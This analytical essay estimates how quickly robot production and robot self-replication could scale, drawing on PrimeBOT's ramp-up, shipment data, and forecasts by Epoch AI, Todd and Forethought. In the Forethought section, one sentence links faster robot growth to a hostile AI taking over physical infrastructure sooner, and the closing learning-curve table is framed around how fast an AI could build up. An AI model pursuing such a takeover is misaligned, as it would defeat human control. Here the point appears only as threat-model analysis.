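PrimeBOT's other well-known figure, one robot every 2.5 minutes, did not change while production ramped up. Xinhua's *A robot rolls off assembly line every 2.5 minutes* (2026) reported it on 23 September, and an executive repeated it on 25 October. At that pace, ten robots take 25 minutes and 240 take ten hours. So some of the growth may have come from running the lines for more of the day, unless the September figure was a target or came from another site.

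The companies have had good reason to publicise the increase in production. Swancor's share price rose 20 per cent on the first trading day after the 10,000th robot, and by then it was about 27 times its July 2025 level. But when Huguang, a wiring manufacturer that also assembles PrimeBOT's robots, had to explain unusual trading in its own shares, it warned that large-scale production, delivery and commercial success were all still uncertain, according to 第一财经's *沪光股份：1—10月机器人专用线束业务实现营业收入约961万元* (2026).

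Even if all the figures are right, this was not replication. Daily output is limited by whichever runs out first, assembly capacity or parts:

robots a day = the smaller of assembly capacity and (parts delivered a day / parts needed per robot),

where the second term refers to the scarcest part. A company can raise the first term within weeks by adding benches and hiring people, as long as its suppliers can raise the second. PrimeBOT's supply of joints did keep up, going from 400 a day to 4,000 in ten days. The share of joints that passed first time rose from 81 to 97 per cent, but this accounts for only a fifth more good joints, so nearly all of the tenfold increase must have come from making more of them.

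PrimeBOT grew largely by shifting existing manufacturing capacity to a new product. China makes most of the world's phones, so it already had the buildings, machine tools and trained workers, and 240 small robots a day use very little of that capacity. The robots went to customers and did not help build the next batch. A self-replicating plant would have had to produce new benches, test equipment and factories for robot joints, as well as something to replace the human workers.

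Growth was already set to slow. DoNews gives Kunshan's next target as 300 robots a day, only 25 per cent more. Lens has a more ambitious plan to make over 10,000 of each model a month, or about 670 robots a day in all. It has developed an automated line that can make 400,000 joints a year, or about 1,100 a day, just over a quarter of the rate PrimeBOT had already reached. Lens also told investors that electronic parts had become much more expensive, as one would expect when many manufacturers want the same parts at once.

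The production ramp is good evidence that final assembly is unlikely to limit robot production in an economy that can already make the parts. A case for slow growth therefore has to identify a delay further up the supply chain.

### Western plants

Figure, an American company, announced a humanoid factory called BotQ in March 2025. Its first production line could make up to 12,000 robots a year, according to The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025). This design capacity doesn't show how many robots Figure makes, how many people work at the factory or whether Figure's own robots help build new ones.

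Shipment figures put a rough upper limit on the output of Western plants. Smart Analytics Global, a market researcher cited by Zhang, estimates that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 44 per cent of the world total, and that Chinese companies shipped more than 97 per cent. These figures imply a world total of about 19,000, of which companies outside China, including Figure, Tesla and Agility Robotics, shipped fewer than 600. BotQ alone could have made ten times that many in six months at its announced capacity.

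The researcher evidently excludes small humanoids, including most of UBTECH's. Otherwise, UBTECH would have ranked first. Shipment figures may also leave out robots that a company keeps for its own factories. There could be few of these, but they matter most for replication.

### How reliable the robots are

Robots can take over from the people in these plants only if they do the work reliably. So far, most factory jobs for humanoids and similar robots are handling jobs, like those of the Cruzr robots at Liuzhou. In April 2026 AGIBOT (2026) announced that several of its G2 robots had joined the tablet production lines of Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that another G2 arrived at Hprose's electronics plant in Nanchang in December 2025 and went through stress tests in loading and unloading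 before it joined the line. Hprose took delivery of a second G2 in June, which suggests that it found the first one useful. But neither announcement includes a failure rate for the robots.

"Gemini Robotics 2.5" (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid running Google DeepMind's AI models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. In packing, one missed part doesn't spoil the others and a person can add it later, but in assembly each step usually depends on the ones before. If every step succeeded 96 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, a robot would complete 17 steps in a row only about half the time (0.96^17 ≈ 0.5).

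Retries improve this a great deal. Suppose that the robot notices every failure, that a failure does no damage and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. With *p* the chance of success at each attempt, *r* the number of attempts allowed and *n* the number of steps,

chance of completing the job = [1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*]^*n*.

Retrying each failed step once cuts the failure rate per step from 4 per cent to 0.16 per cent and raises the chance of completing 17 steps from 50 to 97 per cent. The retries add little time, because only one step in 25 needs one.

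But the robot can't retry every failed step, because it may drop a part out of reach, strip a thread or fail to detect the error. If a share *u* of failures can't be retried and the robot can retry the rest without limit, each step eventually succeeds with probability *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*]. The table applies both formulas to a job of 17 steps and to one of 2,000, about the number of screws in one of UBTECH's humanoids.

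| At 96 per cent success per attempt | 17 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 50% | effectively 0 |
| One retry | 97% | 4% |
| Two retries | 99.9% | 88% |
| Unlimited retries, 1 failure in 10 irreversible | 93% | 0.02% |
| Unlimited retries, 1 failure in 100 irreversible | 99% | 43% |

For long jobs, then, the share of failures that a robot cannot undo matters more than its success rate at the first attempt. Even the rows with one or two retries are optimistic, because failures tend to repeat. A part that reflects light into the camera will probably do so again a second later. If Google's 96 per cent already includes retries, the robot failed the other 4 per cent of the time even after retrying, and the calculation would have to use 96 per cent as the success rate after retries.

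The same figures show how long such a robot could work alone. A robot that picks one part every 30 seconds with 96 per cent success fails about five times an hour. Someone has to come about every two hours if one failure in ten needs a person, or every 21 hours if one in a hundred does. To need help only once in 1,000 hours, like each station in the earlier 200-station example, the robot would have to deal with all but one in 4,800 failures by itself.

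Specialised machines can avoid part of this problem. UBTECH tightens screws with a dedicated system that repeats the same few movements and checks each screw against a target torque. A humanoid would then be needed only for the irregular work around it, and would have to complete far fewer steps in a row. But this makes the plant harder to copy, since someone has to design and build the dedicated machines.

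Robots also wear out. 蓝思科技 told investors that joint modules across the industry generally last for only thousands of operations, and that it was working to raise this to the tens of thousands that industrial use demands. It did not define an operation, but it probably meant something longer than a single movement, or a movement under heavy load, because a joint that moved every ten seconds would make 5,000 movements in about 14 hours. PrimeBOT, by contrast, says it tests joints for around 100,000 cycles, presumably under the lighter loads of a small home robot. A short working life would slow replication, because the factory would have to use part of its output to replace worn joints before it could add any robots.

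## Epoch AI's study of how fast robot production could scale

PrimeBOT expanded final assembly within weeks, but building new factories and making more parts could take much longer. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate both limits in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, demand for robots becomes almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. They work out how many robots the world could be making about three years later.

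Epoch AI assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It mostly sets aside robots that help build robots, which it expects to matter only once many capable robots are in use. Its forecast therefore covers how fast people could build the first large robot workforce.

### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière start from production in 2025 and its trend since 2022.

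| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Industry figures support the trend for robot arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. The federation expects 806,000 in 2029, a rate of growth at which annual installations would double in about nine and a half years. According to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 were more than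 twice the number installed a decade earlier, so the last doubling took less than ten years.

The humanoid trend implies that output quadruples every year, and in 2026 output has grown almost that fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same starting figure as Denain and Rivière, 16,000 units in 2025. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, and output will have doubled about every seven months. Growth within the year looks a little slower, with a doubling time of just over eight months, because shipments rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the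 third quarter.

Other counts differ so much that only a trend within one firm's figures is meaningful. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports world totals of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone from a Chinese industry alliance. IDC, another research firm, counted more than 19,000 from China and put that at 77.9 per cent of the world total, which implies about 24,000 worldwide (TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026)). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes an industry report that puts China's shipments at twice IDC's figure. The counts for 2025 differ too, and Omdia's total is only about 13,000 (TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026)).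 Comparing Omdia's 2025 figure with double the highest count for the first half of 2026 would give a doubling time of about four and a half months.

Even a well-measured trend could break, because it starts from so few robots and most buyers do not want them for labour. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) finds that over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and public venues, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). A theme park may buy a robot because visitors like to look at it, and that demand could run out long before factory owners' demand for cheap labour.

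Denain and Rivière make a similar point about the humanoid trend and are more confident in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers buy for inspection and security. But they add that humanoid makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines, so growth could continue if the robots prove useful. Some companies have not yet started volume production. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first lines for its Optimus humanoid and gave investors no output figure, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

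### How past demand shocks changed growth

Denain and Rivière look at wars to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production. For each product, they compare the yearly multiplier, the factor by which output grew in a year, before and after the shock. The last column divides the multiplier after the shock by the multiplier before it.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
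| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber and drones. Rubber started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with government money. The drone row gives a multiplier of 1.32, which is too low for the growth they also describe, from artisan workshops to more than two million of these drones a year. It is close to the 1.29 a year that their baseline gives for all drones, so the row may count the whole world market.

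A yearly multiplier *m* corresponds to a growth rate *g* = ln *m* in the earlier formula for doubling time. Robot arms now double every eight years, so their multiplier is about 1.09. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 1.52 to 2.4, which would cut the doubling time to between 9.5 and 20 months. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots together, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

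There is some precedent for a slow industry speeding up that much. Production of artillery shells and synthetic rubber was barely growing before their shocks, and shell output then rose 70 per cent a year. Commenting on the LessWrong thread *How quickly could robots scale up*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that humanoid production would grow even faster, something like tenfold a year, if people thought a war depended on it. From a quick look at wartime data, he thought combat aircraft production might have grown tenfold in one or two years and then doubled yearly.

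For their main scenario, Denain and Rivière place the shock at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid growth has by then slowed to a doubling every nine months, a multiplier of 2.52, and that output has reached about 200,000 a year. Three years of faster growth then give

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million, and 200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million,

which they round to a range of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The starting point still looks reasonable. The third quarter's 16,000 humanoids are equivalent to 64,000 a year, and at one doubling every nine months that rate would reach about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

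Demand for robots that could replace most manual workers might be far stronger than demand for shells. But wartime governments can order car makers to build tanks, while robot companies would have to outbid other buyers for factories and parts.

### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider it one of the better comparisons for a humanoid factory, because assembling a car is mechanically closer to assembling a humanoid than most other factory work. Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months, but Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 is realistic if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, while converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

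Those times are for the best cases, and they leave out the planning beforehand and the increase to full output afterwards. FANUC's Chikusei plant took 16 months from announcement to production, and ABB's Shanghai plant took much longer.

The floor space needed for 10 million humanoids a year depends on how many robots a factory can make per square foot. Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, the American factory of Agility Robotics, which has 70,000 square feet and aims for 10,000 robots a year. They discount the target by 40 per cent, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot, and so

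10 million / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet,

or about 10 square kilometres. They compare this to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the calculation assumes at least 12 times its present output from the same floor. Car factories do make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, which suggests that the density is achievable.

Building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The estimate for running them looks low, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher number but expect economies of scale. Their range requires 83 to 250 robots per worker each year, compared with 12 at RoboFab if it reaches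 the discounted target. The world economy could still hire and train 800,000 people, since most of the jobs do not require advanced skills. None of these figures includes the people who make the parts.

### Reducers and other parts

An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot's joint needs a reducer to trade speed for torque. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each kind by the number in one fairly simple humanoid:

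humanoids a year ≤ reducers made a year / reducers per humanoid.

| Kind of reducer | World output a year | Per humanoid | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The lowest result is the limit, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. That assumes nobody else buys any reducers. If each of the 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 has six joints, they used about 3.6 million reducers, more than a fifth of the total. More dexterous hands would lower the limit further. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 28 actuators, or powered joints, in the body of Tesla's Optimus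 and 50 more in its hands. If each actuator had a reducer, one robot would need 78, compared with 22 in the table.

The ceiling may also be too low for cheap robots. PrimeBOT's supply of joints reached 4,000 a day in 2026, or nearly 1.5 million a year. If each joint contains a planetary reducer, this one company's robots would use half the world output in the table, so the table probably misses many small, cheap gearboxes. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that another Chinese company, EYOU, sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and expects to sell over a million in 2026.

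The strain wave type shows why precision reducers are hard to make. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) explains that it works by bending a flexible gear in a controlled way. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth around its outside, and the plug presses those teeth into a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by only two teeth, so the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor. The cup bends constantly in use, and a small flaw in the steel or teeth can make it wear out or crack.

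Manufacturers therefore have to cut the teeth to within micrometres and get the same result on every part. EMAG, which sells machine tools for this work, lists the cup, the ring and the gears of the other two kinds among the parts that need tight tolerances and consistent surfaces. McKinsey adds that strain wave reducers need dedicated tooling, measuring equipment and long qualification, which is testing to show that a new production line's parts are good enough to use. To make more, a company has to order and install the machines, adjust the process until the parts come out right, and then test the parts. A 5,000-hour durability test takes about seven months, and hiring more people does not shorten it.

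These obstacles slow expansion but don't prevent it. Reducers need no clean rooms, and their tolerances are about a thousand times looser than those of computer chips. 中财网 (2026) reports in *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* that two Chinese makers are expanding, one by a million strain wave reducers a year, while the Japanese market leader has a capacity of 3.47 million. McKinsey argues that suppliers of humanoid parts have held back because orders are too small to justify dedicated production lines, a problem that a demand shock would remove. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and to grow 10- to 30-fold with one. If output doubled before the shock and grew 5- to 15-fold in the three years after, it would multiply by 1.7 to 2.5 a year over those three years, between the wartime rates for artillery shells and fighter planes.

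If reducers became more plentiful, other parts would soon run short. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world now makes enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, for the same number. It makes enough planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, for 1.5 million. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take eight times the current production of those sensors and encoders. Denain and Rivière think their estimates are probably too low, because public data are scarce. But McKinsey considers the shortage of roller screws an even more acute risk than the shortage of strain wave reducers, and reports that six-axis force and torque sensors need careful calibration that suppliers have hardly automated.

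All such ceilings are rough estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and the supply data are poor.

### The forecast for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the two methods to forecast the yearly production rate at the end of 2030, three years after the shock. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, so humanoid makers would have only about two years of full-speed production.

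| Type of robot | Achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million that wartime growth rates gave, mainly because factories and reducers limit production. Output could reach the "achievable" range without a demand shock, because it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every nine months from 200,000. Reaching 5 to 10 million would require doubling every six and a half to eight months, so in this forecast unlimited demand raises output to about 1.5 to 3 times the trend. That is a modest gain for such a large shock, and the estimate depends heavily on the nine-month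 trend, which the present market for entertainment and research robots may not sustain.

### Todd's estimate from car factories

A much higher estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, who starts from the car industry's capacity to process material. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories could turn out half as many kilograms of robot as they now do of car, then

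90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry could get there in perhaps under five years, much as car companies switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. He expects buyers for that many because a $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance and power. Today's robot joints may not last nearly that long under industrial loads.

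The weak point in Todd's estimate is its use of weight, which implies that a factory could make more than nine robots in place of each car. By Denain and Rivière's figures, humanoid and car plants produce about the same number of units per square foot. On that basis, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Floor space is probably a better guide to assembly than weight, because a light robot can have as many joints to fit and test as a heavy one. The floor-space estimate is still rough, since it relies on RoboFab's production target.

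Parts would be a bigger problem, because 840 million humanoids with 22 reducers each would need about 18 billion reducers, over 1,000 times current output. The car industry could supply some of them, since its suppliers already cut gears in huge numbers. McKinsey describes one large supplier that signed three partnerships for humanoid actuators in five months. Todd acknowledges that converting car factories may not work and that some other input could become the bottleneck. He calculates that without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling.

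One reader objected to Todd that such precise machines are still built by hand in laboratories and would take 20 years to scale. Companies have since shipped 38,000 humanoids in nine months, so the objection no longer holds for simple models. But Todd's estimate of five years still looks too short for people working without advanced robots. If output were 5 to 10 million a year three years after the shock, it would have to double every three to four months to reach 840 million two years later. Even American synthetic rubber output, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, took over five months to double. Todd guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, but does not derive the figure.

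### What robot labour would speed up

Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten the timelines for scaling up after the first few waves of production, by building factories, making parts and generating training data. The gain would come soonest in assembly. At RoboFab's ratio, a worker accounts for 12 robots a year. An equally capable humanoid working three shifts would account for 36, so a plant could make a replacement for each of its robot workers every ten days. A shortage of assembly workers would therefore end soon after robots could do the job, though this figure, like FANUC's ten days, is not a replication time.

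Construction would gain less. If half of an eight-month building schedule is manual work that robots could finish three times as fast by working through the night, the schedule would shrink to a little over five months. The other half, which might include waiting for concrete to harden and equipment to arrive, would stay the same. The saving would be smaller on a site where people already worked in shifts.

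At first, robots would do little to increase the supply of precision machine tools. The machines that grind gears need accurate spindles, guides and screws, which other precision machines have to make. The industry is also small. The newsletter thebodyproblem puts American production of precision grinding machines at roughly $1.1 billion a year. If machine builders needed nine months to expand, and reducer makers then needed six months to receive and install the machines and seven to test the products, the extra reducers would arrive 22 months after the order, no matter how many robots worked in the assembly hall.

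Qualification might be the last of these delays to shrink. AI could propose better settings and reduce the number of failed trials, as Xiaomi says its software does for phone assembly. Robots could run many tests at once, and engineers can sometimes shorten a durability test by raising the load. But someone still has to show that the harsher test predicts how long a joint lasts in normal use, and for a new design the surest evidence comes from running a joint for that long.

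## Forethought's estimate: robots could double in about a year

In a May 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask how fast robots could build more robots without human labour, once people had built a large robot workforce. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The estimate assumes today's physical technology, cheap and abundant AI to direct the work, and machines that can do all physical work because AI controls robots as well as people control their own bodies. No factory in 2026 comes close to meeting the last condition. The note therefore estimates how fast robots could multiply once machines can do the work, but not when that will be.

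Forethought estimates in its main text that the first doubling of robots and other machines would take "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". The appendix with the calculations gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years, about as long as FANUC's output has taken to double.

Faster growth could let a hostile AI act sooner, because many of the ways an AI could take over require it to control new physical infrastructure.

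### Three stages of growth

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin with people still doing the manual work. AI would watch workers through phone cameras or other sensors, tell each what to do next and reorganise whole factories. This might produce a one-time rise in output of about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers who move to manual jobs. The first two factors come from studies in which the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as their firm's average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as average ones.

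In the second stage, robots would gradually take over the manual work until factories could make more factories without people. The one-year estimate applies to the start of this stage. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines would build things atom by atom. Small machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and so can take in material more quickly.

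### Two ways to estimate the first doubling

Damon Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt suggested the first method, which is the payback calculation that gave 2.5 years for FANUC. It divides the value of US manufacturers' capital by the value they add each year. The note gives these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but they should be trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* puts the capital at $5.46 trillion in 2022, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* puts value added at $2.67 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the result:

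5.46 / 2.67 ≈ 2.0 years.

Forethought considers this somewhat optimistic on its own, but expects AI to get two to four times as much out of the same capital. So its overall estimate of the doubling time is a year or less.

The factor of two to four is the least certain part. It comes from multiplying the gains from better workers and better-run firms, which gives six, and then reducing the result because new factories are hard to build quickly. But a more skilled operator doesn't make a furnace melt steel any faster. According to NIST (2024), the American standards agency, downtime takes up 8.3 per cent of planned production time across much of US manufacturing, so eliminating it would raise output by only 9 per cent. Most of the gain would have to come from running machines faster or for more hours. A plant that works one eight-hour shift could triple its output by running around the clock,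 but a steelworks that already runs continuously has no hours to add.

The second method starts from a single robot. If a humanoid costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, then

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

At $30 an hour, the robot would have to work 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Its price is realistic, since UBTECH's full-size humanoids sell for about $96,000, although those can't yet do that much work. The result depends heavily on the price. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes a mass-produced robot that costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year, and calculates that it would pay for itself in six weeks.

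Forethought lengthens the five months to between one and two years, because robots that multiplied on their own would also have to build factories. It then shortens the estimate, because the price of a robot includes the pay of engineers and managers whose work AI could do. If that pay is half the cost, the doubling time halves, to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first.

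### From payback time to doubling time

Forethought treats a two-year payback time as a two-year doubling time. That would be right if all the new machines started work together at the end of the two years. If returns were reinvested instantly, the doubling time would be 0.69 times the payback time, or about 17 months.

Construction delays work in the other direction. The table shows their effect, using the same formula as the FANUC calculation.

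| Payback time | Doubling time with no delay | With 6 months' delay | With 1 year's delay | With 2 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.5 months | 6.5 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 2 years | 17 months | 20 months | 24 months | 29 months |

Payback time and doubling time are equal when the delay is about 53 per cent of the payback time. For a two-year payback time, that delay is just over a year, so Forethought's shortcut is reasonable for its first method. It works less well for the second, because a five-month payback time with a one-year delay gives a doubling time of nine months.

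The relevant delay is shorter than the construction time because a builder spends the money gradually. Binder estimates that it is about half as long. Most factories take one to two years to build, which suggests a delay of six months to a year.

### What counts as capital

The $5.46 trillion includes intellectual property as well as machinery and buildings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Industry Fixed Assets* explains that fixed assets include software, and NIST reports that intellectual property made up a third of US manufacturers' capital in 2022. Robots that copied a factory could reuse its designs and software for almost nothing, so it makes sense to leave this third out. That shortens the payback time to 1.4 years.

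But the calculation also leaves out the robots that would replace the workers. FRED's *Compensation of employees* puts manufacturing pay at $1.25 trillion in 2022, or 47 per cent of value added. If each robot does $240,000 of work a year, replacing all the workers would take about 5.2 million robots. At $100,000 each, they would cost $0.52 trillion.

| What the calculation includes | Capital, $ trillion | Reinvested each year, $ trillion | Payback time, years |
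|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed assets, as in the note | 5.46 | 2.67 | 2.0 |
| Buildings and equipment only | 3.64 | 2.67 | 1.4 |
| Buildings and equipment, with wages still to pay | 3.64 | 1.41 | 2.6 |
| Buildings, equipment and robots to replace all employees | 4.17 | 2.67 | 1.6 |

The last row fits the note's assumptions best. With a delay of six months to a year, it gives a doubling time of 17 to 20 months if productivity doesn't rise. Replacing worn-out equipment would lengthen this slightly, since NIST puts manufacturers' depreciation at $194 billion in 2021, about 7 per cent of the value added in the table. If AI raised the output of the same capital by even 50 per cent, the doubling time would still fall to about a year.

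The five-month payback time is too short because it leaves out buildings and equipment. By the same figures, US manufacturing has about $700,000 of these for every $240,000 it spends on pay. A robot that took over the work would need them too, unless it could share them with other shifts. Including them raises the payback time to about 19 months.

The price of a robot is also misleading because it reflects the cost of making one more robot when the factories for its motors, reducers and chips already exist. Once robot makers had bought all the reducers those factories could supply, making another robot would require a new reducer factory.

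### Value added is not a stock of machines

To double its capital, an industry has to produce more buildings and machines, but US manufacturers mostly make other things. Thomas's *U.S. Production* puts their value added in 2025 at $2.4 trillion in 2017 prices, including $498 billion from chemicals, $292 billion from food, drink and tobacco, and only $141 billion from machinery. Even allowing for inflation since 2017, machinery makers would need roughly ten years to add value equal to that of the equipment in US factories. This comparison overstates the time needed, because computers and vehicles also count as equipment, and the price of a machine includes parts from other industries. But a food factory can't switch to making machine tools just because they have become more valuable.

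The two-year figure therefore applies to an economy that has already shifted towards making machines. Forethought notes that capital grows much more slowly today partly because so little of it is used to make more. It expects the shift to speed up growth at first, since converting an existing factory is quicker than building a new one. That is plausible for car plants, but less so for the precision tools that robot makers need most.

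Manufacturing statistics also exclude the mines and power stations that factories depend on. NIST estimates that for $2.42 trillion of value added in manufacturing itself in 2022, other industries contributed another $1.98 trillion, including $355 billion from mining. If *T*ₘ is manufacturing's payback time and *T*ₛ that of its suppliers, the payback time for the whole system is their average, weighted by value added:

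*T* = 0.55 *T*ₘ + 0.45 *T*ₛ.

If manufacturing pays for itself in 1.6 years but its suppliers take four, the whole system takes 2.7. Foreign suppliers would also have to grow, since US manufacturers imported about a fifth of their intermediate goods in 2022. Binder has since calculated the doubling time for the whole supply chain under full automation and also finds that it is about a year, so leaving out suppliers does not seem to invalidate the note's estimate.

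### Mines that take years to open

One reader of the note objected that new mines could not open fast enough. According to figures he cited, exploration and feasibility studies typically take over a decade, followed by 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction and starting production.

Davidson asked how much of that was bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go if people and robots worked day and night with ten times the budget. He also argued that robots could double every year even with a three-year wait for each mine, because their owners could start enough mines at once to have eight times as many three years later. They would need to put more of their robots into mining, but he thought this was feasible because mines cost much less than the rest of manufacturing's capital.

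Davidson is right that a delay does not by itself cap the growth rate, but it ties up capital. If the number of mines doubles every year and each takes three years to build, there are seven under construction for every one in operation. With spending spread evenly over the three years, the unfinished mines hold about 2.4 times as much capital as the working ones. Mining provides 8 per cent of the value added in US manufacturing and its supply chain. If it also needed 8 per cent of the capital, the unfinished mines would add 19 per cent to the capital required, which would slow growth noticeably but not stop it.

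His reply works less well for the first few years. Until the first new mines opened, robot makers would have to use existing mines, stockpiles and scrap, or outbid other buyers. The robots themselves need little material. At 80 kg each, ten million humanoids weigh 0.8 million tonnes, while a year's production of cars weighs about 135 million tonnes. New factories and power stations would need far more material than the robots. Starting many mines at once also requires enough known deposits. Some of these might be too expensive to mine today, and using them would avoid much of the exploration but make each tonne cost more.

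Forethought doubts that resources would be a bottleneck, because shortages have never capped economic growth. People found new deposits, used less or switched to other materials. But they did this while the economy was growing by a few per cent a year, and a yearly doubling would leave much less time to adjust.

### Why growth might speed up

If robots and the machines that make them cost half as much to produce, the same factories could make twice as many and the growth rate would double. In many industries, costs fall as producers gain experience, a pattern known as a learning curve. Forethought looks at how many times production must double before the cost halves. It takes 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. The figure for computer chips is only 0.2, which Forethought treats as an outlier. The investment firm ARK Invest gives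 a figure of 1 for robots but has not published its data.

From these figures, Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Let *k* be that number and *D* the length of the first doubling. After *n* doublings, the next one takes

*D* × 2^(−*n*/*k*).

The table starts from a first doubling of one year. Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by about 1,000.

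| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (*k*) | Time for ten doublings | Growth needed before robots double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | Never happens |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 380 million times |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 140,000 times |
| 1 | 2 years | 52 times |

Even slow learning would therefore greatly reduce the time an AI needed to build up from a small base. But the formula can't hold for long. With *k* at 3, the doubling times would never total more than 4.8 years, so the number of robots would become infinite within five years.

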